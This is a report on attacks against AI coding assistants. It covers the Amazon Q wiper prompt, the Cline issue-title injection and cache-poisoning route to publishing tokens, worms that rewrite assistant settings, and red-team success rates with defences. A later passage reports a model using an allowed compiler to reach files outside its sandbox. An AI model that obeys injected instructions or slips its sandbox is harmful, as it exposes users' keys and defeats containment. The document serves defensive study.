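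The choice of judge affects all of these rates. When DeepSeek-Coder-V2 replaced GLM-5.1 as the judge of Qwen's output, the success rate rose from 80% to 100% without the defence and from 40% to 61% with it. Gadey and colleagues used the stricter judge, GLM-5.1, for their main results, but they do not report a human check of its verdicts.

All three models are small compared with those in leading commercial assistants, and the experiment began with the poisoned code already in the library. An organisation that builds its library from its own reviewed code would be hard to attack this way. One that collects public code automatically might not notice a single bad example among thousands, although a static analyser could find some such examples because the flaw is in ordinary code.

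## Attacks through the makers of assistants: Amazon Q and Cline

An attacker who can alter a coding assistant itself reaches everyone who installs the next update, not just the people who open a particular project. Outsiders did this to Amazon Q in July 2025 and to Cline in February 2026. Neither attack did much damage, but both reached users through official releases.

Both attacks also went through the automation that software projects use on GitHub. This automation starts automatically when, for example, someone proposes a change or reports a bug. It often also builds and publishes new versions, which requires secret access tokens. A stranger who can start an automated job and run code inside it may be able to get those tokens.

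### Amazon Q, July 2025

Amazon Q Developer is a coding assistant from Amazon's cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS). Its extension for Visual Studio Code had been installed more than 964,000 times since launch, according to SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with ‘wiper’ prompt* (2025). That total doesn't show how many people received the altered version.

The extension's code is public, and AWS tested proposed changes with its own build service, CodeBuild. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) traces the attack to a GitHub token in the CodeBuild settings that had broader permissions than it should have. In a second bulletin, AWS (2025) explains how an outsider could get such a token. A build runs whatever code the contributor submitted, and that code could copy the build machine's memory, where the token was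 stored. The attacker could then use the token to add code directly to the project.

Zenity Labs' *Reconstructing a timeline for Amazon Q prompt infection* (2025) pieces together the next steps from public GitHub records. On Sunday 13 July, an account called lkmanka58 opened an abusive complaint about Amazon Q. That evening (all times are UTC), a different account added a harmless-looking file to the project. Within an hour, lkmanka58 put a destructive prompt into the file. Twenty minutes later, the same account changed the script that packages the extension to make it fetch the file and build it into the product.

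The intruder took some care to hide this. The packaging change worked only in production builds, so test builds would look normal, and lkmanka58 copied its description from an unrelated, legitimate change. The prompt never appeared in the main branch of the code.

AWS released version 1.84.0, which contained the planted code, at 20:29 on 17 July. The project's developers removed the packaging change about 27 hours later, and version 1.85.0 followed at 03:58 on 19 July. The altered version was therefore current for about 31 hours.

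The prompt instructed an AI agent to delete the user's files and cloud resources. The planted code was supposed to start Amazon Q's command-line agent, give it this text as its task, allow it every tool and turn off confirmation requests. The agent would therefore have received the text just as it receives a request from its user, although news reports called this a prompt injection. Even an agent that separated instructions from data perfectly would have had no reason to distrust the source, and could have refused only because the task was so destructive.

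### What Amazon and the attacker said

On 23 July, AWS described the incident as an "attempted" code modification, SC Media reported that week. This understated what had happened, because AWS had already shipped the code to customers. In the 25 July version of its bulletin, AWS says that the malicious code went out with the extension but failed to execute because of a syntax error, and so changed nothing in customers' systems.

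In *Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent*, the attacker gave a different explanation to 404 Media, the news site that broke the story. The attacker said they wanted to expose Amazon's "security theater" and had deliberately made the code defective, as a warning to see whether the company would admit to the breach.

These accounts are compatible, since the syntax error could have been the deliberate defect. The care taken elsewhere makes an accidental error somewhat less likely, but careful programmers still make typing mistakes, and a person caught planting a destructive prompt has a reason to call it harmless. The Stack's *Five questions for AWS after a troubling supply chain breach* calls the error "likely intentional", but no published evidence settles whether it was.

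Accounts also differ on whether the code ran. The security company Wiz says in *CodeBreach* that it executed on users' machines but failed because of a typo, and The Stack reports that people could see the faulty prompt executing. Most likely, the extension tried to start the agent and the attempt failed. AWS's statement would then be true of the deletion but not of all the planted code.

AWS concluded from reading the code that no customer had lost anything. If the code could not start the agent, it could not delete anything through it. Wiz also concluded that the attack had failed. Corey Quinn, a commentator on AWS quoted by The Stack, doubted that Amazon could know that no customer had lost anything. The prompt told the agent to record its deletions in a file on the user's own machine, which Amazon could not see. That would be a fair criticism of a claim to have checked customers' computers,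 but AWS's conclusion did not depend on checking them.

It is less clear how the intruder first got in. The attacker claimed to have submitted a pull request in late June from an account with no special access and to have received "admin credentials on a silver platter". Zenity Labs searched the public records for June and found no activity by lkmanka58 in the project. The attacker may have used another account, or the date may be wrong. AWS has confirmed that someone took the token from a build machine's memory, which is broadly consistent with the attacker's account, but The Stack reported that outside researchers had not seen the pull request used to take it.

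AWS published its first bulletin nearly five days after it released the repaired version, and only after the press had reported the story. The Information's *AWS Took its Time Disclosing Security Flaw in AI Coding Tool* points out that an earlier warning would have let customers check their computers at once. The delay mattered less because the attacker's code did not work. If the attacker had planted a working program to steal passwords, customers would not have known during those days that they needed to change their passwords.

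A month after the incident, Wiz found that outsiders could still take over other AWS projects through CodeBuild. Four projects accepted automatic builds only from approved GitHub accounts, which they identified by number. But the check also accepted any longer account number that contained an approved one. Wiz registered an account with such a number and gained administrator rights over the repository for AWS's JavaScript toolkit, a toolkit Wiz found in 66% of cloud environments. AWS had added protection against memory copying after the Amazon Q attack but had missed one of the processes that held a token. AWS corrected the account check within 48 hours of Wiz's report. AWS (2026) said in January 2026 that its logs showed no sign that anyone else had used the flaw.

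### Cline, December 2025 to February 2026

Cline's coding agent comes as an editor extension and a command-line tool. On 21 December 2025, its maintainers set up an AI agent, Anthropic's Claude, in GitHub's automation service to sort incoming issues (the bug reports and requests that people post on a project's GitHub page). According to Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026), any GitHub user could start the agent by opening an issue, and it could run commands.

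In *Clinejection*, the security researcher Adnan Khan (2026) showed how an attacker could use this to obtain Cline's publishing tokens. The automation copied each issue's title into the agent's prompt, so an attacker could write a title containing an instruction to install a package of their choosing. Packages can run their own scripts during installation, so the attacker's code could run without Claude reading it. Khan tested this on a copy of Cline's repository with Claude Opus 4.5, and the agent complied in every attempt.

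The job that sorted issues had seemingly modest permissions and could not change Cline's source code, but it shared a cache with the rest of the project's automation. A cache stores files from one run to save time in the next. The job that published a trial version of Cline every night took its software libraries from this cache.

The attacker would still have to get altered files into the cache, where an ordinary job cannot overwrite an existing entry. But GitHub deletes the least recently used entries when a project's cache grows beyond 10 GB. An attacker could fill the cache with junk until GitHub deleted the genuine entries, then save altered files under the same names. GitHub had made this easier in November 2025 by deleting the excess immediately instead of once a day.

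At about two in the morning, the nightly job would load the altered files and run the attacker's code with access to the tokens. The tokens were meant for the trial version, but they could also publish the main product. The two extension marketplaces issue tokens to a publisher, not for a single extension, and on npm the trial and main versions of the command-line tool were the same package.

These techniques were already known, but the agent was new, and it let a stranger run commands by writing a sentence. Previously, as Khan notes, an attacker usually had to contribute code or take over a maintainer's account to do that.

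### The unanswered report and the wrong token

Khan reported the problem on 1 January 2026 through GitHub's private reporting system and by email. Khan followed up on 8 January, messaged Cline's chief executive on 18 January and wrote to the company's security address again on 7 February, but received only an automatic ticket number. Khan published the findings on 9 February, and Cline removed the vulnerable automation within 30 minutes. The company later told Khan that its response time had been "unacceptable".

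Cline also tried to replace its publishing tokens that day. It replaced the ones for the two extension marketplaces, but for npm it deleted the wrong token. The npm management page where it checked its work listed no active tokens, even though the exposed one was still active.

On 10 February, Khan received an anonymous email whose sender claimed to have working credentials for npm and for Open VSX, an extension marketplace. Khan passed this on to Cline, which replied the next day that it had revoked every token and had found no unauthorised releases.

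At 11:26 on 17 February, someone used the remaining npm token to publish version 2.3.0 of the command-line tool. Apart from the version number, the only change from the previous version was an added installation step that put OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source AI agent, on users' machines without their having asked for it.

*Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* (Likhith, 2026) reports that the security company StepSecurity detected the release 14 minutes later. Cline published a clean version about eight hours after the attack began. StepSecurity counted roughly 4,000 downloads in that time, according to *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems* (2026). The number of affected people may be smaller, because automated systems also download packages, but Microsoft saw a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day.

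The GitHub Advisory Database's *Unauthorized npm publish of cline@2.3.0 with modified postinstall script* (2026) rates the severity as low. That rating is reasonable for what the release did, but the same installation step could have run any program with the user's permissions. Commenters on the technology site LWN (2026) wondered why someone who could install anything would choose OpenClaw, and the motive remains unknown.

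The extension would have been a much bigger target than the command-line tool. Cline had recently reached five million installations, and many editors update their extensions automatically. If an intruder obtained the marketplace tokens before 9 February, they could have sent an altered extension to these users. Cline compared every extension release from that period with its own records and found nothing unauthorised.

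### What is known about the intruder's route

Some links are better supported than others in the account of the Cline attack as a single chain, in which somebody wrote a malicious title, stole a token and published OpenClaw.

The strongest evidence of an actual attempt is in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (Bargury, 2026). Michael Bargury, a co-founder of the security company Zenity, also investigated the Amazon Q attack. According to public records, an account called glthub-actions, a misspelling of the name GitHub's own automation uses, copied Cline's repository on 28 January. Twelve minutes later, it opened an issue containing a prompt injection. About five minutes after that, the issue was closed under the new title "user error".

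Between 31 January and 3 February, Cline's nightly release jobs failed at a final clean-up step, which produced no output. Khan recognised this unusual failure as a sign of Cacheract, a tool Khan had written and published to demonstrate cache attacks.

| Step | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger could steer the issue-sorting agent | Cline's own account and Khan's tests on a copy | Established |
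| Somebody tried to do so on 28 January | Public records of the issue | Established |
| The agent ran the intruder's code on Cline's system | The cache failures three days later, and the success of Khan's tests | Inferred |
| Somebody altered the cache | Failures matching a known tool | Likely |
| The intruder took the npm token through the nightly job | The cache failures and the anonymous email | Likely |
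| Somebody used that token to publish version 2.3.0 | Cline's investigation | Established |
| The same person carried out every step | The fit between the events | Unknown |

The anonymous email deserves some weight because its sender correctly said that the npm token still worked when Cline believed it didn't. But the sender was probably wrong about the Open VSX token, which Cline says it had already replaced. The email could have been a bluff that was half right by chance.

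Khan writes that the publisher was "presumably" the person who had exploited the flaw, and considers the issue-sorting agent the most obvious entry point, but not a proven one. The *Claude Code transcript* (2026), a record of an AI-assisted investigation dated the day after the release, leaves open whether version 2.3.0 was published by glthub-actions or by a third person who had obtained the stolen tokens.

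Khan's article appeared 12 days after the malicious issue, so the intruder did not learn of the weakness from it. Other researchers had already described the general mistake of giving such agents too much power. Bargury's timeline also records that Khan had placed test code in a copy of the repository on 2 January, and an observant outsider might have noticed it. Khan has stated that these tests did not touch Cline's own repository, according to a passage reproduced by the AI Incident Database.

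### Two uses of a prompt

The Amazon intruder got in by copying a build machine's memory, which required no AI, and then delivered a prompt to customers. The Cline attacker probably got in through a prompt, but the attack delivered an ordinary installation step that would have worked the same way on a machine without AI.

A better-behaved model could have done more to prevent the Cline attack than the Amazon one. If Cline's agent had always ignored instructions in issue titles, the attacker could not have reached the tokens this way. But an attacker can open one issue after another and needs to succeed only once, so an agent that resists most attempts would not be enough. Amazon's agent could at best have refused one particular order. The intruder could have shipped conventional malware instead, and the model's judgement would then have made no difference.

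Matt Moore of the security company Chainguard blamed the Amazon attack on badly managed credentials, telling The Stack that "AI wasn't the problem. It was the bait." That is largely right, since the same stolen token could have damaged any kind of software. But credentials only half explain the Cline attack. A long-lived token made the final step possible, but the AI agent had also allowed commands to be run through a public text box. Cline now says that giving such an agent command access is equivalent to giving it to every GitHub user. It has removed the agent and switched to short-lived credentials for publishing on npm.

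### Worms that change an assistant's settings

In 2026, several attackers used worms, malicious programs that copy themselves from one victim to the next, to alter the settings of assistants already on developers' machines. These attacks did not require a flaw in the assistants' makers. Most of these worms belong to or imitate a family called Shai-Hulud, which hit about 800 npm packages in late 2025, according to SecurityWeek. Such a worm steals a developer's publishing tokens and uses them to add itself to that developer's packages or repositories, where other developers download it.

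In August 2025, malware from an attack on Nx, a popular build tool, ran the victims' own copies of Claude, Amazon Q and Gemini to search for secrets. The later worms also change what these assistants do afterwards.

The security company Socket described the worm SANDWORM_MODE in February 2026, and CrowdStrike's *Denying the Worm* (2026) gives a detailed account. The worm came in 19 npm packages, some with names resembling well-known tools such as Claude Code. On a developer's machine, it first stole the credentials that were easy to find, then waited two to four days before unpacking the rest of its code. It then installed its own tool server and added it to the settings of Claude Desktop, Cursor, Visual Studio Code and Windsurf.

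The assistants would then treat the server, connected through MCP, as a trusted tool. The server supplied instructions for them to read access keys quietly and hand them over. As with INSEC's editor extension, the attacker's software is already on the machine and could do much of the harm directly. Using the assistant probably helps disguise the attack, because a coding agent that opens files and contacts a tool server looks normal.

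CrowdStrike's attempt to detect the worm supports this. Its engineers examined 14 of the worm's behaviours and found that nine produced a usable signal. Only two were distinctive enough to justify alerting customers, because legitimate agents and release systems do most of the same things. SC Media reports that Socket could not tell whether Shai-Hulud's creators or imitators wrote SANDWORM_MODE. npm has removed all the packages. CrowdStrike counts packages, not infected machines, and regards the campaign as a proof of concept for a new kind of attack, so the campaign is not evidence of widespread harm.

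Miasma spread further, appearing on 3 June 2026 in 57 npm packages and, at the same time, in ordinary GitHub repositories. SafeDep's *Miasma Worm Targets AI Coding Agents via GitHub Repos* (2026) is the original report on the GitHub infections. In one case, the worm altered five of one developer's repositories within 49 seconds. It added a credential-stealing program and made small changes to project files that would start the program in different tools.

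| Tool | What starts the program | Does a model have to obey an instruction? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code and Gemini CLI | A start-up command, when a session opens in the project | No |
| Cursor | A standing rule that asks the agent to run the program | Yes |
| Visual Studio Code | An automatic task, when someone opens the folder | No |
| npm | A replaced test command, when someone runs the project's tests | No |

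Only the Cursor rule is a prompt injection. The others use features that run commands directly, so improving a model's judgement would not stop them. SafeDep, which sells protection against such attacks, says that opening an infected folder is enough to trigger one. But SafeDep's *Config Files That Run Code* (2026) adds that most of these tools first ask the user whether to trust the folder. It says that developers click through this question without reading it, but does not say how many do.

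SafeDep initially found 123 affected repositories, including two from Microsoft's Azure cloud business. SafeDep's *Miasma Worm* reports that on 11 June, 86 of them still contained the malicious program, 21 were clean and 16 were no longer public. Newly discovered cases brought the number still infected back to 123, spread over 56 accounts. Larger organisations had mostly cleaned up, while students, small teams and individual developers had not.

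Some maintainers had repaired only the main branch of their code, but the worm had also added itself to other branches, which are parallel versions of a project. It usually forged the maintainer's name and an old date on the change. These branches get fewer visitors, so each probably exposes few people. GitHub's search covers only the main branch, so the true number of infected repositories is likely higher than searches show. It is unknown how many developers opened an infected repository and lost credentials.

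SafeDep could not say at first how the worm had gained access. GitHub's logs later showed that, for the developer with five infected repositories, the worm had used an access token created in January. The token had remained valid after the developer replaced other tokens and rebuilt two laptops. An earlier infected package had probably stolen it.

Tenable found that, besides using shared projects, Miasma searches the developer's home folder for assistants' settings files and adds a start-up command to them. Opening the assistant can then restart the malware even in a clean project. Dataminr reports that somebody has published what appears to be Miasma's source code, which can target 13 coding agents and two other tools. Other criminals could therefore reuse the method without developing it themselves.

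Another Shai-Hulud wave, ChainDrop, followed in August. The Register reported that it infected 444 npm packages and could start when someone opened a project in Visual Studio Code, according to *The worm you catch by opening a file* (Heaton, 2026). Together, these packages get around two billion downloads a month, counting all versions, infected or not. By October, Trent (2026) was describing this kind of attack as ordinary in *Self-Propagating Supply-Chain Worms Are Now Routine*.

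## Defences in coding agents and how they have performed

An injected instruction does harm only if it reaches the model, the model follows it, the agent's software carries out the resulting action, and the machine holds something worth stealing or changing. Makers of coding agents have put defences at each of these points, but every defence has gaps, and an attack succeeds when it gets past all the defences in its path.

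### Training the model and filtering what it reads

The most direct defence is to train the model to ignore injected instructions. The instruction hierarchy approach trains the model to give the product's built-in instructions the highest priority, followed by the user's request and then text from tools and files. Another method, SecAlign, uses pairs of answers to prompts that contain an injection, and trains the model to prefer the answer that ignores the injection. Maloyan and Namiot report that SecAlign reduced the attack success rate from 96% to 2%.

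*GPT-Red* (2026) describes a model that OpenAI trained to attack its other models, so that the company could fix their weaknesses before release. GPT-Red improved through self-play, in which models practise against each other. A model hardened this way should resist the attacks that GPT-Red can find, but it may do less well against an attacker that searches differently.

Training helps in cases where permission settings cannot. An agent setting up a project has to install packages, and it can recognise a listed package that does not belong there only by using good judgement. However, training only makes the agent less likely to follow malicious instructions and does not guarantee that it will refuse them.

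Filters check text before the model acts on it. The simplest ones look for known phrases, so an attacker can get past them by rewording or encoding the instruction. Anthropic uses what it calls probes to inspect tool results and flag anything that looks like an injected instruction. A maker can update a filter without retraining the model. However, a very strict filter would also block legitimate instructions in project files, and a filter that looks for instructions would miss CodePoisonRAG's insecure examples because they contain none.

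### What the developers' tests found

Developers publish test results in system cards, which describe how they evaluated a model before release. Anthropic published its card for Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026. For the coding tests, the security company Gray Swan used an automated attacker called Shade. Gray Swan trained Shade on 40 coding scenarios against earlier Claude models, then ran it on the same scenarios against newer models, with 200 attempts at each scenario. Gray Swan did not train it further against the newer models.

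Gray Swan later produced a stronger version of Shade by training it for longer and on more varied attacks. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded and, in brackets, how many of the 40 scenarios had at least one successful attempt. All three models could reason before answering.

| Model | Original attacker | Original attacker, with probes | Stronger attacker | Stronger attacker, with probes |
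|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% (31) | 2.05% (18) | 56.87% (38) | 12.80% (36) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% (27) | 0.39% (11) | 90.93% (40) | 18.21% (40) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.30% (7) | 0.09% (5) | 19.47% (36) | 15.76% (35) |

The results for Opus 5 show that an attack's success rate depends heavily on the attacker. With the same model, scenarios and number of attempts, a better attacker raised the rate from 2.68% to 90.93%. According to VentureBeat, Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a coding environment in February 2026, but that result holds only for the attacker used at the time.

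Against the stronger attacker, the probes stopped about 80% of the attacks that would have succeeded on Opus 5 but only about 19% of those on Sonnet 5. One possible reason is that the few injections that succeeded on Sonnet 5 looked more like ordinary text.

Fable 5.1 has a separate filter against misuse for hacking, which passes suspicious requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The stronger attacker's prompts set off this filter about 64% of the time, and every successful attack was on a request passed to the older model. The filter therefore made users more exposed to prompt injection. Fable 5.1 answered 2,826 requests itself and followed none of the injected instructions. This is encouraging, but the filter had already removed the requests that looked most like hacking, so the rest were not a fair sample of the attacks. Anthropic says it is working on how its filters interact.

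Anthropic calls these test conditions deliberately permissive, because real attackers usually do not know the system they are attacking, and repeated attempts raise the risk of detection. Both points apply to many private systems, but Cline's automation was public, and Adnan Khan could test the attack on a copy of the repository without alerting anyone.

The same card includes a test in which the attacker could not adapt. It used fixed attacks that Gray Swan chose from public competitions because they worked on many models. With 15 attempts, the chance of at least one success against Fable 5.1 was 0.3% in coding and 1.0% across coding, other tool use and control of a computer screen. Across the same range of tasks, the rate for Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash was 9.2%. Anthropic describes this as the best result from another developer, with most other models between 24% and 53%. Gray Swan ran the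 test, but Google's figure comes from a competitor's system card.

OpenAI's tests cover several kinds of agent work and do not isolate coding. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks, in which the user tries to override higher-ranking instructions, and on 3.77% of indirect attacks, which arrive through material such as web pages and code repositories. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that the newer GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct attacks and 97.13% of indirect ones. The indirect figure is the relevant one for coding agents because their users are normally the victims of attacks.

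| Result | Success rate | Attempts allowed | Could the attacker adapt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 with probes, coding | 12.80% of attempts | 200 per scenario | Yes, to the scenarios and to earlier Claude models |
| Fable 5.1, fixed attacks, coding | 0.3% after all attempts | 15 | No |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash, fixed attacks, mixed tasks | 9.2% after all attempts | 15 | No |
| GPT-6 Sol, indirect attacks, mixed tasks | About 2.9% | Unclear | Unclear |

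These numbers are not a sound basis for ranking the three companies, and they do not cover the newest models. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026), and OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November.

### Why a review of 78 studies reports more than 85%

Maloyan and Namiot concluded in a January 2026 review that adaptive attacks succeed more than 85% of the time against state-of-the-art defences. Some system cards report rates of 3% or less, but those figures measure something different.

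Although the review covers 78 studies, its figure for adaptive attacks rests mainly on one, *The Attacker Moves Second* by Nasr and colleagues, which tested attacks on detectors that a company can add to an existing model. The review's table lists six such detectors. In their original tests, fewer than 3% of attacks got past the best detector and fewer than 12% got past the worst. When attackers could adjust their text to each detector, between 78% and 93% got through. The average was 86%, but two of the six detectors let through fewer attacks than the review's headline figure suggests.

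The attackers in that study worked directly against the defence they were testing, using automated search, reinforcement learning and, where they had access to the model's internals, mathematical optimisation. Shade was trained on older models and relied on its methods transferring to the target. Attacks developed against the target itself should be more effective.

Much of the remaining gap comes from how success is counted. An attacker who searches until something works cares whether a system can be broken at all, and the number of failed attempts matters much less. In the same test of Fable 5.1 with probes, the stronger version of Shade succeeded in 12.80% of attempts but in 36 of 40 scenarios (90%). The 90% measures something closer to what the review's figure measures, and the two figures are also similar in size.

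The review has weaknesses. Its abstract counts 42 attack techniques and 18 defences, while its introduction counts 31 and 12. Another of its 85% figures, from a test suite called MCPSecBench, is the share of attacks that compromised at least one platform, so an attack counted even if every other platform resisted it. Maloyan and Namiot did not repeat any of the experiments, and most of the models tested are now old. Still, newer evidence supports their main warning that a defence may stop a fixed list of attacks but fail against someone who is trying to beat it.

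### Approval and sandboxes

If the model follows a planted instruction, the agent's software can still block the resulting action. The oldest method is to ask the user for approval. This can stop an action that is plainly unrelated to the task if the software requests approval for the right actions and describes them accurately, and the user reads the request.

AWS's *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025) explains that Amazon Q ran several ordinary search and network commands without asking for confirmation because it treated them as harmless, although an attacker could use them through injected instructions to run code or leak data. Amazon added confirmation requests in July 2025. It made a similar change to Kiro, its AI code editor, on 1 August, but only for users in the more cautious of Kiro's two modes.

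More questions also interrupt developers more often, and Wu and colleagues found that many already approve requests without looking closely. Anthropic has responded by handing most of these decisions to a classifier. In Claude Code's auto mode, now the default, the classifier blocks proposed actions that look dangerous, while the probes check incoming text. Fatigue doesn't affect the classifier, but it has to infer from context whether an action serves the user, so it can make the same general kind of mistakes as the model it checks.

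A sandbox limits which files an agent can open and which addresses it can contact, whatever the model decides, so it does not depend on judging intentions. If the developer's access keys are outside the sandbox, an injected instruction to read them fails. The sandbox cannot protect what is inside it, though. An agent that may edit the project can still write a flaw into it, and the developer will later run that code outside the sandbox. An agent that is allowed to post to a code-hosting site can also post stolen material there.

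Sandboxes can also have holes. Anthropic reports that a testing partner ran Fable 5.1 in a sandbox but let it send code to an outside compiler. In one of thousands of trials, the model used the compiler to retrieve files it should not have been able to reach, and the partner then found that Fable 5 had done the same. Anthropic rated the incident low severity because no attacker was involved and nothing was damaged. The partner has fixed the hole, but an attacker could have injected an instruction telling an agent to look for it.

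Maloyan and Namiot compared four systems for adding skills and extensions. They listed GitHub Copilot's as sandboxed, Claude Code's as partly sandboxed, and Cursor's and Codex's as not sandboxed.

### Credentials, signatures and scans

Limiting an agent's credentials reduces what an attacker gains from a successful injection. Maloyan and Namiot describe an attack in which an agent read a malicious issue in one repository and then disclosed data from others. The agent's access token covered all the user's repositories, and the connecting software did not require confirmation before each read. A token for only the first repository would have kept the agent out of the others, even if the model still followed the malicious instructions. Short-lived credentials, which Cline adopted for publishing after its break-in, limit how long a thief can use them. An attacker can still do anything the credential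 allows while it remains valid.

Signatures and pinning protect the software around the model. A digital signature lets the editor check that an extension came from its stated publisher and that nobody has changed it since. Pinning keeps an installation on one version until somebody chooses to update. The proposed Enhanced Tool Definition Interface would apply both to the tools that agents use, so that a tool's description could not change after a user had approved it.

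These checks would probably have exposed the altered Claude Code extension in Cursor's marketplace. They would have done less against the Amazon Q attack, because a signature on that official release would have been genuine. Pinning would have helped customers who skipped the bad version, but it also delays security fixes.

Scanning finished code can catch a flaw whether it came from a poisoned model, a manipulated prompt or a programmer's mistake. But it happens too late to stop commands the agent has already run, and it can miss disguised payloads such as those in the CodeBreaker attack.

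The AI Now Institute, a policy research organisation, warns that an AI agent scanning untrusted code can itself fall victim to an injection in that code, in which case the scan would expose the developer's machine. A conventional static analyser does not follow instructions in the text it reads, so it makes sense to run one first and to give any AI reviewer very little access.

### Three disclosures

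IDEsaster, a set of more than 30 vulnerabilities disclosed in December 2025, affected AI code editors and agents including Cursor, GitHub Copilot, Codex, Roo Code and JetBrains' Junie. Microsoft had already fixed the Copilot flaw in August by requiring users to turn on automatic approval themselves.

GhostApproval followed in July 2026 and affected Amazon Q, Claude Code, Augment, Cursor, Google Antigravity and Windsurf, whose approval requests could mislead developers about what they were approving. *GhostApproval Flaw Hits Six Major AI Coding Assistants* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google and Cursor fixed it, while Augment and Windsurf acknowledged it but had released no fix by 9 July. Anthropic disputed that it was a vulnerability, calling the scenario "outside our threat model".

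The Information's *Same Flaw Found in Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI and GitHub Copilot* appears to be about Plugin4Shell, which dates from September 2026. The article describes flaws in agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft as an immediate risk to businesses.

The GhostApproval case is the clearest example of a safeguard failing in ordinary software rather than in the model. According to Wiz, which discovered the flaw, several of the agents had correctly identified the sensitive file they were about to change, but the approval window did not show this to the developer. Better model training would not have fixed the window, and the repair does not make the model less likely to act on planted text.

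Anthropic argued that a user who trusts a folder and approves an edit is responsible for the decision. This is partly right, since trusting a malicious project is dangerous in many other ways. But approval requests exist so that developers can refuse, and they cannot sensibly refuse an edit whose real target is hidden. Wiz recommended that the software flag any change outside the project, which seems a small burden compared with the risk.

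### One instruction, two agents

Suppose an attacker files a false error report for the web shop from the first section. The report includes an instruction, worded as a routine diagnostic step, to collect any access keys on the machine and send them to an outside address. A developer asks an agent to find the cause of the error.

Two agents use the same model. One runs with the developer's full permissions, has unrestricted internet access and does not ask for approval. The other can read the project folder but cannot change it, run commands or contact outside addresses, and its environment contains no keys.

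| Stage | Full access | Read-only, no secrets |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the report | The instruction enters the prompt | The instruction enters the prompt |
| Deciding what to do | The model may obey | The model may obey, just as often |
| Looking for keys | Finds keys for the cloud servers and the package registry | Finds only the project's files |
| Sending them | Succeeds | Has no means of sending |
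| Result | The attacker can use the keys until someone cancels them | The developer may get a useless or misleading answer |

For the agent with full access, everything depends on the model. If it obeys a fraction p of such reports, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n reports succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.02, the chance that at least one report succeeds is 51% after 35 reports and 87% after 100. For a model ten times as resistant, with p = 0.002, the chance is 18% after 100 reports and 86% after 1,000. Submitting false reports takes very little effort, so the added resistance delays a successful attack and gives defenders a better chance of noticing it. These figures assume that each report succeeds or fails independently, which is only roughly true. In Anthropic's tests, successes clustered in certain scenarios, so some targets would be compromised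 sooner than the formula predicts and others might never be.

If the restrictions work, the restricted agent has no chance of losing the keys, whatever the value of p. But the planted text could still persuade it to recommend a harmful package, which a developer with full access might then install by hand.

The restricted agent cannot repair the error, so a practical compromise is to divide the work between two agents. The restricted agent reads the report and returns only a limited answer, such as the name of the file that probably contains the fault. A second agent, which can edit the project, receives this answer and the developer's request but never the report itself. The attacker might still send the second agent to the wrong file, but that is a much smaller problem than a stolen key.

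CaMeL, a research system, develops this idea further. One model plans the steps using only the user's request, and another, which has no tools, extracts information from untrusted text. Ordinary software tracks where each piece of information came from and blocks uses that the rules forbid. Maloyan and Namiot report that CaMeL achieved provable security on 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a standard test of agents. This design may be harder to apply to coding, because the right next step often depends on what the agent finds in the project.

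### Can the model itself be fixed?

In a December 2025 article, "Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)", the UK's National Cyber Security Centre argues that prompt injection may never be fully preventable because language models have no equivalent of the safe database query. It says designers should therefore limit what a manipulated model can do. Maloyan and Namiot similarly call for changes to the architecture "rather than ad-hoc filtering approaches".

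AI developers put more emphasis on progress in the models. OpenAI writes in its account of GPT-Red that "commonly used robustness evaluations have already been saturated by our latest models", and presents stronger automated attackers as the way to keep improving. Anthropic calls Fable 5.1 "our most robust Fable-class model to date", but also warns that fixed sets of attacks can give "a false sense of security". It recommends its two layers of defence because an attack "would have to defeat both independently to succeed".

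The developers do not claim to have solved the problem, and their products also use containment. The main disagreement is over how much protection a low attack success rate provides. A model that errs once in a thousand ordinary tasks may be good enough, because nobody is choosing those tasks to make it fail, but an attacker can choose tasks for that purpose and repeat whichever one works. The developers' best reply is that most attackers are less capable than Shade, and that every reduction in the success rate makes an attack slower, more expensive and easier to notice.

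The evidence so far supports the National Cyber Security Centre's position on agents that hold valuable credentials. A rise from 2.68% to 90.93% when only the attacker improved is hard to reconcile with relying on the model alone. Training matters more as the restrictions loosen, and developers who want an agent to install packages, edit code and consult the web must partly rely on its judgement.
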